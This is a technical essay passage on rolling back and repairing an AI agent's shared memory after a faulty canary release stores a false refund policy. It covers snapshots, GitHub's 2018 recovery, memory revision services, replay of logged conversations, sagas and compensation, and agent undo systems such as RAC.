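When a team finds a fault weeks after promotion, the canary version's entries are already mixed in with everything else the agents have written to the shared store. The simplest remedy is to return the whole store to its state before the trial.

### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

A snapshot is a copy of a store at one moment. Most teams take snapshots on a schedule, so the last one before a fault may be hours old. Point-in-time recovery restores the last snapshot before a chosen moment, then repeats the changes recorded in the database's log up to that moment. If the shop takes a snapshot every midnight and the trial began on Monday at 9:00, recovering the store as it was when the trial began means restoring Monday's midnight snapshot and repeating nine hours of changes.

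Restoring memory to an earlier moment loses everything written after it. In the shop with the 30-day refund window, the agents write 120,000 entries during the four-day trial, and restoring to the start of the trial removes all of them to get rid of 200 false ones. Restoring to a later moment hardly helps, because the canary version writes 50 false entries a day, or about one every half hour. Almost any copy that keeps some of the trial's sound entries also keeps some false ones.

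The later a fault is found, the more sound entries a restore removes. Suppose the team promotes the canary version and finds the fault 30 days later. The canary version has handled every conversation since then and, at the same error rate, has written another 30,000 false entries. A restore would remove these along with about 990,000 sound ones.

A restore also reverses deletions. If a customer asked the shop on Wednesday to delete her data, Monday's copy still contains it. The team would therefore have to keep a list of deletion requests and carry them out again after the restore. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion also has to reach summaries, search vectors and all other derived copies.

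Restoring less than the whole store does less damage. At the end of the four-day trial, the figures are:

| What the team restores | Entries removed | Sound entries among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shared store | 120,000 | 119,800 |
| The memory of customers on the canary version | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| The false entries only | 200 | 0 |

The middle row is possible only if the shop keeps a separate store for each customer and assigned each customer to one version for the whole trial. For the last row, someone has to identify the 200 entries.

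### Why GitHub refused a quick restore

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains why the company's engineers accepted a day of poor service instead of quickly returning to their usual database servers. During maintenance, GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast lost its connection to the company's network hub for 43 seconds. In response, the software that decides which servers accept writes gave that role to servers on the West Coast.

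When the connection came back, each coast had writes that the other lacked. The East Coast had a few seconds of writes that it had not yet copied to the West Coast. The West Coast kept accepting new writes, and had more than 30 minutes' worth by the time the engineers decided what to do.

Going back to the East Coast servers would have discarded the data written in those 30 minutes. GitHub instead treated the West Coast data as current and rebuilt the East Coast databases to match it, an approach it calls failing forward. Meanwhile, programs on the East Coast had to send their writes across the country, which was so slow that many users couldn't use the site.

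GitHub backed up its databases every four hours, but it stored the backups with a remote cloud provider, and restoring several terabytes took hours. Engineers tested the restore procedure every day but had never needed it to rebuild a whole cluster of databases. They restored the East Coast servers from the backups, and the servers then caught up by copying newer writes from the West Coast. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes.

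The engineers saved the writes that had not been copied from the East Coast, using the database logs, and dealt with them afterwards. One of the busiest clusters had 954 such writes. Users had already repeated some of these changes themselves. GitHub was working out which of the others it could merge automatically and which required contacting users.

Like GitHub, the shop could keep its newest memory in service, set aside the doubtful entries and review them separately. But copying GitHub's writes forward produced correct databases because the writes on both coasts were correct. If the shop restored a snapshot and repeated every later write, it would bring back the 200 false entries.

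Time limits can also cause losses during a recovery. GitHub's software dropped about 200,000 webhooks (automatic messages to other programs) that had expired while waiting in the queue, and engineers then raised the time limit. Version histories of agent memory expire too, so a team should export them before it starts a long repair.

### What two memory products can revert

Memory Bank, Google's memory service for agents, saves a new revision every time a memory changes, and an operator can return a memory to an earlier revision with one command, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also tells customers that they can roll back to an earlier version. In practice, they fetch a document's old text and write it back as a new edit.

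| | Google Memory Bank | Anthropic memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| What one restore covers | One memory | One document |
| Normal length of history | 365 days, adjustable | 30 days, or longer for recent versions of existing documents |
| History after deletion | 48 hours | The rest of each version's 30 days |
| Record of who made a change | Labels that the developer adds | Session, API key, user or service account |
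| Search for changes | Within one memory, by label | Across a store, by session, time or kind of change |

Google's one-year history suits the shop better, because the false entries cause wrong answers only after day 30. But an operator can turn the history off for a single request or for the whole service.

The 48-hour limit is a greater risk because Memory Bank can delete an old memory by itself if new information seems to invalidate it. Suppose the canary version wrongly concludes on Monday that a customer no longer wants evening deliveries, and Memory Bank deletes her preference. The shop has until Wednesday to recover it, but the trial runs until Thursday.

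Anthropic's 30-day retention period starts when an agent writes a version, even if that version stays current for months. Suppose an agent saves a customer's shoe size in March and the canary version deletes the document in May. The March text is by then more than 30 days old, and the service may delete it at any time, because Anthropic always keeps recent versions only for documents that still exist. If the canary version had overwritten the shoe size instead, the March text would probably survive.

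Google's Memory Bank also keeps some information that consolidation normally destroys. When it merges new information into an old memory, the revision stores both the merged text and the new information on its own. If the merged text reads "Customer plans to return the boots within the 60-day window", the team can look up which part was new.

Anthropic has raised a store's size limit from 2,000 documents to 10,000, so the canary version's 6,000 entries would now fit in a single trial store.

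### Reverting everything one release wrote

Neither company documents a command that reverts all the changes made by one release. A team would have to write its own program and do some of the preparation before the trial.

With Memory Bank, the steps could be:

1. The canary version labels every memory it generates with its version number.
2. The team saves the service's replies. For each memory that the canary version updated or caused to be deleted, the reply gives the revision before the change.
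3. To revert the release, the program restores each of those revisions and deletes the memories that the canary version created.

Without the saved replies, the program would have to send at least one request to check each memory in the shop's service, because the documented search covers one memory at a time.

Anthropic's product needs less preparation because it automatically records who made each change. *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, the Korean edition of Anthropic's reference page on listing versions, lists a filter for changes made in a given session but none for the agent's version. The team therefore first needs a list of the canary version's 2,000 sessions. It can then request each session's changes, restore the documents that the canary version edited or deleted, and delete those it created.

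Giving the canary version its own API key would not make the search easier. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, an agent's changes are filed under the session, not under the key used to start that session.

The 2,000 searches and 6,000 corrections make 8,000 requests, which take about 13 minutes at ten a second. Finding the earlier text of edited documents takes some additional requests. Documents that have changed again since the trial are harder to repair. Suppose the canary version adds the false 60-day refund window to a customer's document on Tuesday, and the stable version adds her new address on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's text would remove the false window but also lose the address. The program can detect the later change, but someone has to combine the earlier and current texts.

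The program would also miss notes that the stable version based on a false entry, such as its promise that a customer could return her boots until 12 March. Ding and colleagues call the ability to trace such notes rollback traceability, which requires every action to link to the records behind it. Anthropic's product provides part of this. Agents open memory documents with ordinary file tools, so the record of a session shows which documents the agent opened. A team can search these records for every session in which an agent read a false entry, then check the notes written in those sessions, though the agent may have read the entry without using it.

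### Rollback by description

*ChronoMem*, published in July 2026, lets a user request a rollback in ordinary language, such as "go back to before we talked about the Paris trip". It works with Google's toolkit for building agents. Each time an agent writes to a user's memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory with a short description of what changed.

To choose a version, ChronoMem searches these descriptions by wording and by meaning, which gives two ranked lists. It combines them with the formula

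score = 1 / (60 + rank by wording) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A version ranked second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323. One ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, so the formula favours versions that both searches rank highly. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

The researchers tested this on two existing collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench:

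1. The agent takes in the whole conversation.
2. It receives a request to go back to some earlier state. The request describes the state but gives no date or version number.
3. It answers questions as if it had never seen anything later.

ChronoMem was compared with three alternatives that leave the memory unchanged. One only tells the model to disregard later information, another gives it the full conversation with the same instruction, and the third searches for relevant passages. Of the three, the search method did best on the question-answering tests.

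| | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chose exactly the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Chose a version at most two steps away | 31.2% | 58.0% |
| Answer score with ChronoMem, three models | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |
| Answer score with the search, three models | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |

The paper's text gives 39.4% instead of 33.4% for choosing the right version on MemoryAgentBench. The answer scores measure slightly different things, since LoCoMo's gives partial credit for overlapping words. The model scored below 3% on both collections when told to disregard later information.

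ChronoMem usually restored the wrong version, yet its answer scores were higher than its rate of choosing the right one. This is probably because every write creates a version, so neighbouring versions differ by a single change and give the same answer to most questions. The answer score is therefore a weak test of a rollback. In the shop, a version saved three writes too late could still contain the 60-day refund window but yield correct answers to every question about shoe sizes. The researchers also didn't test how the three models, all of them small, scored when given the right version, so it's unclear how many wrong answers came from choosing the wrong one.

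Restoring the wrong version is hard to undo because ChronoMem deletes every version after the one it restores. An engineer might be able to rebuild the deleted versions from its separate log of individual writes, but the paper describes no command for doing so. ChronoMem updates an external search index only after restoring the memory, so if that update fails, a search can still return entries that the rollback was meant to remove.

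Saving the whole memory on every write takes a lot of space. If each write adds one entry, *n* writes store *n*(*n* + 1)/2 copies of entries. That is 20,100 for a customer with 200 entries, which is manageable. A single store for all 120,000 of the shop's entries would need about 7.2 billion copies, unless the software shared unchanged data between snapshots, as a database branch does.

### Why saved logs have the better record

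Restoring an earlier state often disappoints in practice. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports of people using the recovery features of 38 agent systems, most of them for programming. Rollback fully recovered the task in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved changes too. (More exactly, they had not yet committed them to the project's history.)

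Saved logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair it. Most of the evidence comes from public bug reports, which people rarely write when a feature works, so these figures are not success rates. AI agents did the initial grading, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports concern interrupted or damaged tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about long-term memory.

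### Rewind, repair, replay

A log becomes more useful if a system can run it again after the repair. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail server that worked this way. They wanted to help operators who discovered, hours or days later, that a wrong setting or a faulty upgrade had been losing mail. Their method has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator restores the server's entire storage to a moment before the fault.
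2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause, for example by correcting a spam filter or removing an upgrade.
3. **Replay.** The repaired server processes all the requests again that it has received since that moment.

A separate program in front of the server records each request before the server handles it. It logs what the user wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, because replaying a faulty server's results would repeat its mistakes. GitHub could copy results because its databases had processed the writes correctly.

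A recorded request has to mean the same thing after the repair. Mail programs often identify a message by its position in a folder, so "delete message 5" may refer to a different message once the repaired server has delivered mail that it previously lost. Brown and Patterson therefore gave every message a permanent identifier. They also converted relative times into fixed dates.

Like ChronoMem, their storage device destroyed all later snapshots when it restored an old one. They instead took a snapshot of the current state and then copied the old files forward, so the operator could reverse the undo. With 10,000 mail accounts, this took nearly ten minutes, compared with eight seconds for the device's own restore command.

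The server received 6.7 requests per second at busy times and replayed 8.8 per second, so replaying half an hour of busy traffic took about 23 minutes. During the procedure, new mail waited in a queue, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them.

### Output that users had already seen

A replay can contradict what users saw the first time. If the operator tightens the spam filter, a message that someone read yesterday may be missing today. Brown and Patterson's system stores a short fingerprint of what it originally showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. It does not notify users about new messages, since the replay is meant to recover lost mail. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox explaining why, with an apology.

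Users may also have acted on what they saw. If someone deleted a message after reading it and the replay produces different text, they might have wanted to keep the corrected message, so the system cancels the deletion and tells them. It mostly intervenes like this when a later request would destroy something.

Failed deliveries need different treatment. When the server rejects a message, the sender may phone the recipient or write to someone else. If the sender has already received the final failure notice, the replay doesn't deliver the message, because nobody knows what the sender did next. The system therefore delays that notice, typically by four hours, to give the operator time to fix the server. It immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying.

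Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage. They had not yet tested whether the method helped real operators, or whether users accepted the explanations.

### Running old conversations through the stable version

For agents, the saved conversations can serve as the log. The shop could apply the method to one customer at a time:

1. **Rewind.** The team restores the customer's memory to its state before the canary version first wrote to it.
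2. **Repair.** It puts the stable version back in charge of that customer.
3. **Replay.** The stable version reads the customer's later conversations in order and writes new memory entries from them. It sends no replies and takes no actions.

Anthropic's Dreams can do something similar, since it builds a new memory store from an old one and saved session transcripts. Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them, so they can outlast the memory's 30-day history.

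Customers on the stable version don't need a replay if the shop assigned each customer to one version and the two groups shared no memory. Suppose each of the shop's 10,000 customers has four conversations during the trial. With 5% of customers on the canary version, the team has to replay 2,000 conversations.

Assigning individual conversations at random makes the replay larger. Once the canary version has handled one of a customer's conversations, the stable version may read the canary's notes and repeat their errors, so the team should replay all of that customer's later conversations too. The replay then covers about 4,800 conversations, including 2,800 that the stable version handled.

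Brown and Patterson's system can replay requests from different users at the same time, because one person's mailbox rarely affects another's. An agent's conversations with different customers can be replayed the same way if each customer has a separate memory. General lessons drawn from many customers are an exception, because they may depend on the order of all those customers' conversations.

### The cost of a full replay

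If the shop finds the fault 30 days after promotion, it has to replay 302,000 conversations. At 20 seconds each, replaying them one after another would take 70 days, or about 17 hours with 100 running at once. At Goyal and Ray's median cost of about 76 cents per history, rebuilding would cost roughly $380 for the 500 customers in the trial and $7,600 for all 10,000, if their histories were about as long as those in the tests.

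The team could save money by replaying only the parts affected by the fault. Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 constructed cases about shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer, and the repair software was told which memory was at fault. Their method follows recorded links from that memory to everything that used it. It keeps whatever has independent support and repeats only the affected steps that lead to the answer.

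| Method | Correct answer after repair | Fault returned later | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Repeat only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Repeat about three-quarters of all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

The third column covers only cases the method had repaired. The researchers asked the last question again using the repaired memory and counted how often the answer was wrong. Repeating most of the steps barely changed the immediate result but made the repair much more likely to last, at about four times the cost. The shop needs a lasting repair because its customers may not come back for weeks.

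These tests provide little evidence about cleaning up derived records. The software examined 143 entries that might have inherited a fault, found independent support for 141, and removed none as unsupported. Its standard was lenient, because one unaffected source was enough to keep an entry, even if that source supported only part of it. For example, an entry about a customer's boots and her 60-day refund window could be kept because of her order, which confirms only that she bought the boots.

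### A second reading gives different notes

A repaired mail server should file the same message the same way each time, but a language model's notes vary from run to run, so the replay can omit a detail that the stable version would have saved the first time, or add a new mistake. This is another reason to leave unaffected customers' memories alone.

The wording of the notes will differ, so the team has to check the rebuilt memory with test questions instead of fingerprints. The team now knows which fault to look for, which it didn't during the trial, so it can ask about refunds with the date set to 45 days after a purchase.

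The team should keep the transcripts after the replay in case it finds another fault. The transcripts may also be useful to the agent. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to consolidate, the agents kept the raw records by default and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate.

Dates also need care, as they did for the mail server. If a customer wrote "I'll send them back next Friday" five weeks ago, the stable version must be given the date of her message. Otherwise it may save the wrong Friday.

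### Transcripts that contain the faulty version's replies

Brown and Patterson could omit the faulty server's output from the replay, because a request to delete a message makes sense without it. But the stable version can't interpret a customer's "Yes, please" without reading the canary version's replies, including its statements about the 60-day refund window. After reading them, the stable version may save the same false entry the team just removed.

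The risk is considerable. When Shen and colleagues let agents read an earlier agent's unsafe decision from a shared store, the agents usually made the same kind of choice. The shop could lower the risk by marking each of the canary version's replies as the words of a withdrawn version and giving the stable version the current refund policy. It could also tell the stable version how to treat each kind of statement:

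| What the transcript contains | What the stable version saves |
|---|---|
| The customer gives a new address | The new address |
| The canary version says she has 60 days to return her boots | An agent told her 60 days on Tuesday, but the policy is 30 days |
| She says she will return them in six weeks | She made this plan after hearing 60 days, so check it with her |
| She asks the agent to delete her reminder for day 30, since she has 60 days | Keep the reminder and ask her about it |

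The second row is like the explanatory notes in the mail system, except that the agent is the reader. In the last row, the stable version handles her request the way the mail system handles a deletion based on text that has since changed.

Applying these rules takes judgement, because the customer may not mention the 60 days when she describes her plan. The mail system avoids this difficulty by treating any later request as possibly dependent on the changed message if the two affect each other. The shop could likewise mark every plan that a customer made after hearing the wrong refund window. Some of those plans would have been the same anyway, so the agent would sometimes ask customers to confirm things they had already settled.

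## Effects that restoring the store does not undo

Even if the stable version replays the events and rebuilds every memory entry that the canary version spoiled, a customer who got an $80 refund on day 45 still has the money, and another is still planning her return around a 60-day window. These effects lie outside the memory store, so the shop needs a new action to deal with each one.

### Undoing a long process one step at a time

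Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as a cash machine paying out money. Such an action can only be compensated for. Lindsay (2008), in *Jim Gray at IBM*, gives the example of a missile launch, for which the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, applied compensation to long processes. A single transaction that runs for hours holds on to parts of the database and delays shorter ones. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, which they called a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the whole sequence is

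*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The drawback of a saga is that other programs can run between its steps and use a result that the saga later reverses.

### A refund with one step that has no compensation

In the shop, a customer returns a pair of boots that cost $80:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open a return for the order | Close the return |
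| 2 | Remove the loyalty points she earned | Give the points back |
| 3 | Book a courier to collect the boots | Cancel the courier |
| 4 | Pay $80 to her card | None once the payment settles |

If no courier is available, step 3 fails. The program gives back the points and closes the return, and no money has left the shop. If the program had made the payment first, the same failure would leave the customer with both the boots and the $80, and the shop could only ask her for the money back.

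If *m* steps follow the payment and each fails 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^*m*. With the payment first, *m* is 3 and the chance is 5.9%, so about 59 of every 1,000 refunds would go to customers whose returns then fall through. The chance is zero only if no steps follow the payment, so a step without a compensation should come last. Databases likewise defer a real action until the transaction commits, according to lecture slides on *The Transaction Concept*.

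Only one such step can come last. If the shop also sends a confirmation email, it should do so after the payment, because a program can keep retrying an email until it succeeds, but a bank may refuse a payment permanently.

This order protects the shop only from failures that occur while the process is running. When an agent reads a false entry about a 60-day window and approves a refund on day 45, all four steps succeed and nothing triggers the compensations. By the time someone finds the fault, most of the compensations no longer make sense; for example, there is no point in cancelling the courier once the boots are back in the warehouse.

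### How an error leaves the memory store

The false refund window can leave the store in several ways:

| Where the error goes | Example | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| A message | The agent emails a customer that she has 60 days | Send a correction |
| A payment | The agent refunds boots on day 45 | Ask for the money back or accept the loss |
| Another system or agent | The agent enters a day-60 deadline in the warehouse's schedule | Correct the copy and whatever came from it |
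| A person's beliefs | The customer plans to return the boots after a long trip | Tell her about the mistake or honour the 60 days |

Copies can bring the error back. Suppose the shop repairs its memory store, but the warehouse's agent has saved the wrong day-60 deadline in its own memory. When that agent next sends an update, the shop's agent may save the deadline again, this time as new information from a trusted source.

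A correction helps a customer only if she reads it in time. If she has already let the 30 days pass, the shop can honour the promise in the false entry. If 100 customers bought $80 boots, refunds would cost at most $8,000. Each customer would then need a memory entry recording the exception, or the next agent will refuse the return.

A complete undo is possible when every effect stays inside one system. *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State* (Mishra, 2026) describes a small change that wipes out all of a test application's records, which a coding agent then restores from a snapshot. This works because the application runs in an emulator, a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, made by the company that published the post. Ang and colleagues point out that such a system could include outside services only if those services offered versions of their own state or the system imitated them.

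### New statements with no link to their source

Like AI agents, ordinary programs read their own data and write new data from it. If a price in a shop's database is wrong, the invoices based on it are wrong too. Agents and ordinary programs differ in how easily someone can find these resulting errors.

A database table can include a foreign key, a column that identifies a row in another table. If every refund records which policy it relied on, one query finds all the refunds made under policy 7:

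```sql
SELECT id FROM refunds WHERE policy_id = 7;
```

An agent that reads about the 60-day window may save "customer has until 12 March", which contains no identifier for the entry it came from.

Databases have this problem too, since many totals and exported spreadsheets have no foreign keys. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork to record which transactions had used which data, so that people could correct an error and everything based on it. Most people who considered the idea were discouraged by the bookkeeping and by how slow it was likely to be, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

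An ordinary program derives data by fixed rules, so an engineer can read invoicing code, see which columns depend on a price, and recalculate them. But an agent can draw a different kind of conclusion each time it reads the same entry, so an engineer can't read code to find out which data depends on that entry.

### How fast false entries could multiply

A simple model gives an idea of what could happen to the shop's 200 false entries. Let *F* be the number of false entries, *r* the number of times a day that agents read each one, and *p* the share of those reads that produce a new false entry. Agents then add *Frp* false entries on the first day, which makes the total *F*(1 + *rp*). After *n* days, the total is

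*F*(1 + *rp*)^*n*

If *r* is 5 and *p* is 0.2, the number doubles every day, and 200 entries become 1,600 in three days. These values are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Reads per entry per day (*r*) | Share producing a false entry (*p*) | After 3 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 215 billion |
| 5 | 0.02 | 266 | 3,490 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 202 | 225 |

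The last row assumes, as before, that each of the shop's entries has a 2% chance of being read on a given day. Agents need a note about one customer's boots only when she comes back, but they might read a general entry about refunds many times a day. One false general entry could therefore do more damage than many false notes about individual customers.

A total of 215 billion is impossible, because the model would require 51,200 new false entries on the ninth day and the shop's agents write only 30,000 entries of any kind a day. Growth would slow before then, because similar entries compete for the same searches. If agents read false entries 1,000 times a day, however many such entries exist, they add 200 false entries a day. The total is then 800 after three days and 6,200 after 30.

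The model also assumes that every new false entry is as likely to mislead an agent as the original, and it leaves out effects outside the store and any corrections. If the team removes a share *d* of the false entries each day, the daily growth factor becomes 1 + *rp* − *d*, so the number of false entries falls when *d* is greater than *rp*.

### Tests of whether agents repeat stored mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how stored mistakes affect later work. They used three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent received one to four examples of similar past tasks. The researchers started each memory with 100 to 180 examples and varied what the agent could add:

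| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the third hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to what they call experience following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, including any mistakes in it.

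A repeat of the driving test isolated the effect of the mistakes by keeping the same retrieved examples but replacing the agent's own paths with correct ones. Performance with the agent's own paths was worse from the start. When the agent saved every task, the gap widened as the test went on, as expected if errors produce further errors. With the strict check, the gap closed.

Cleaning up the memory helped only if the judge was good. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that agents had used at least five times with poor results on average. This raised the network agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check judged the results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did. In the shop, a judge that reads the same false entries might approve the 60-day window and remove a correct entry.

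Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have replaced. The strict check also relied on known answers, which a shop rarely has for its conversations.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that write general rules from completed tasks. A faulty rule can lead an agent to make a mistake, and a model that later reads the record of that task may write the same rule again. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the second rule in place.

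They compared agents that stored such guidance with agents that used it for one task and then discarded it, keeping only the records of what happened. After ten rounds of learning, the agents attempted new tasks:

| Model and type of task | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
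| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped every time, but this doesn't prove that errors were reproducing. Stored guidance could also do harm because it was written for a different task.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for inherited faults more directly. They flagged a rule if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules that came from records influenced by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, in one case by 55 points. They caution that this is only an association. A difficult type of task could cause both the old rule and the new one to be flagged. They also give no group sizes, so it's hard to tell how reliable the 55-point difference is.

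Neither study gives a value for *p*. But the newer one separates the chance that an agent produces a faulty rule from the chance that the memory system keeps it, and *p* can be split the same way. The chance that the system keeps a faulty rule can vary a lot. In the write-back test by Shen and colleagues, Graphiti discarded most unsafe decisions unless they were logged directly.

### Undo systems for agents' actions

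A developer can write a saga in advance only if the steps are known, and many agents choose each step as they go. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built software that records an agent's tool calls and compensates for whatever it actually did. When a call fails, RAC works as follows:

1. It tries the call again if the problem seems temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
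3. If that fails too, it compensates for all the completed calls, starting with the most recent.
4. It tells the agent what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

RAC needs pairs of tools in which one reverses the other, such as book_flight and cancel_flight. The developer can specify these pairs, or the tool's description can include them. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer them.

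In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. The researchers ran each system three times with each model:

| System | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent told how to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
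| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC did worse with the stronger model, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to establish a difference, but the failures show that logging every action doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

RAC did better on easier tasks. On simulated customer-service cases in online retail, it succeeded every time, while the ordinary agent succeeded 90% of the time. A run could also count as a success if the agent handed the case to a person and left no unwanted effects.

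*SagaLLM* (2025) plans the whole process in advance, including the compensations, and saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning to help reverse it. An unexpected failure can make it replan. In one test without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a live shop, each could be a new mistake, such as cancelling a courier that a customer is waiting for. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues had to modify the published code to get it to run.

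RAC has two stated limits. It always reverses everything the agent did, even if only one step was wrong, and it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. The researchers chose this second behavior because many harmless actions, such as printing text, have no opposite, and stopping for each one would interrupt normal work. But an email has no opposite either, so RAC would skip a wrong email as if the agent had never sent it.

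*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that before an agent runs, its developers sort its actions by whether it can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. The agent would then need explicit permission for any action it can't compensate for. *POLAR* (2026) objects that in existing systems, people can check a rollback only after it has run.

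The main difficulty with using RAC for a memory fault is that it starts only after an error. A refund on day 45 is a successful tool call, so it would not trigger RAC. The log would still be useful afterwards, particularly if the agent reads its memory through a tool, because it would then show both the memory entries the agent opened and the payments it made. With the links that Ding and colleagues call for, an operator could trace one bad record to a limited list of outside effects to compensate for.

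### Slowing the spread

A team can slow the growth in the model by reducing *r* or *p*. Limiting who can read new entries reduces *r*. Suppose the shop lets only the canary version read them, and this cuts the reads of each entry from 5 a day to 0.25. With *p* still at 0.2, the 200 false entries grow to 232 in three days instead of 1,600.

Recording sources can reduce *p*, because the software could then refuse to save as fact any conclusion supported only by another agent's conclusion. If this prevented half of the new false entries, *p* would fall to 0.1. With *r* back at 5, there would be 675 false entries after three days. Recorded links also increase *d* by helping the team find and remove false entries, as in MemTX's repair of derived records.

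The software could record these links whenever it builds a prompt, calls a tool or updates the memory, which Ang and colleagues identify as natural points for such tracking. If each of the shop's 30,000 daily entries lists ten entries that the agent had read, the shop stores 300,000 links a day, which is a small number for a database. If the software stores only direct links and follows them when needed, storage avoids the exponential growth that Wood described.

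Following these links can flag far too many entries, however. The 200 false entries are about 0.17% of the 120,000 that the shop's agents wrote during the trial. If every new entry listed ten randomly chosen earlier ones, about 1.7% of the new entries would list at least one false entry. If the next entries each listed ten of those, about 15% would have a false entry somewhere in their history, and one step later 81% would. Most of the flagged entries would be sound. Keeping each customer's memory separate limits this because an agent then has fewer unrelated entries to read. Recording only the entries that the agent actually used would narrow the list further, but the agent might leave one out.

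Delaying irreversible actions mainly limits the damage outside the store. The shop could require a person to approve every refund more than 30 days after purchase, and the payment program could take the purchase date from the order instead of from agent memory. A false entry then couldn't cause a late refund unless the person made the same mistake. The delay also reduces *p*, because a refund that hasn't gone out leaves no receipt for an agent to save as evidence of a 60-day window. MemTX similarly blocks refunds while entries are tentative, but the block ends once the entries pass their checks.

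The shop can't delay a reply in a conversation for days. The customer reads within seconds that she has 60 days to return the boots, so the shop has to record what it told her and correct it while she still has time to return them.
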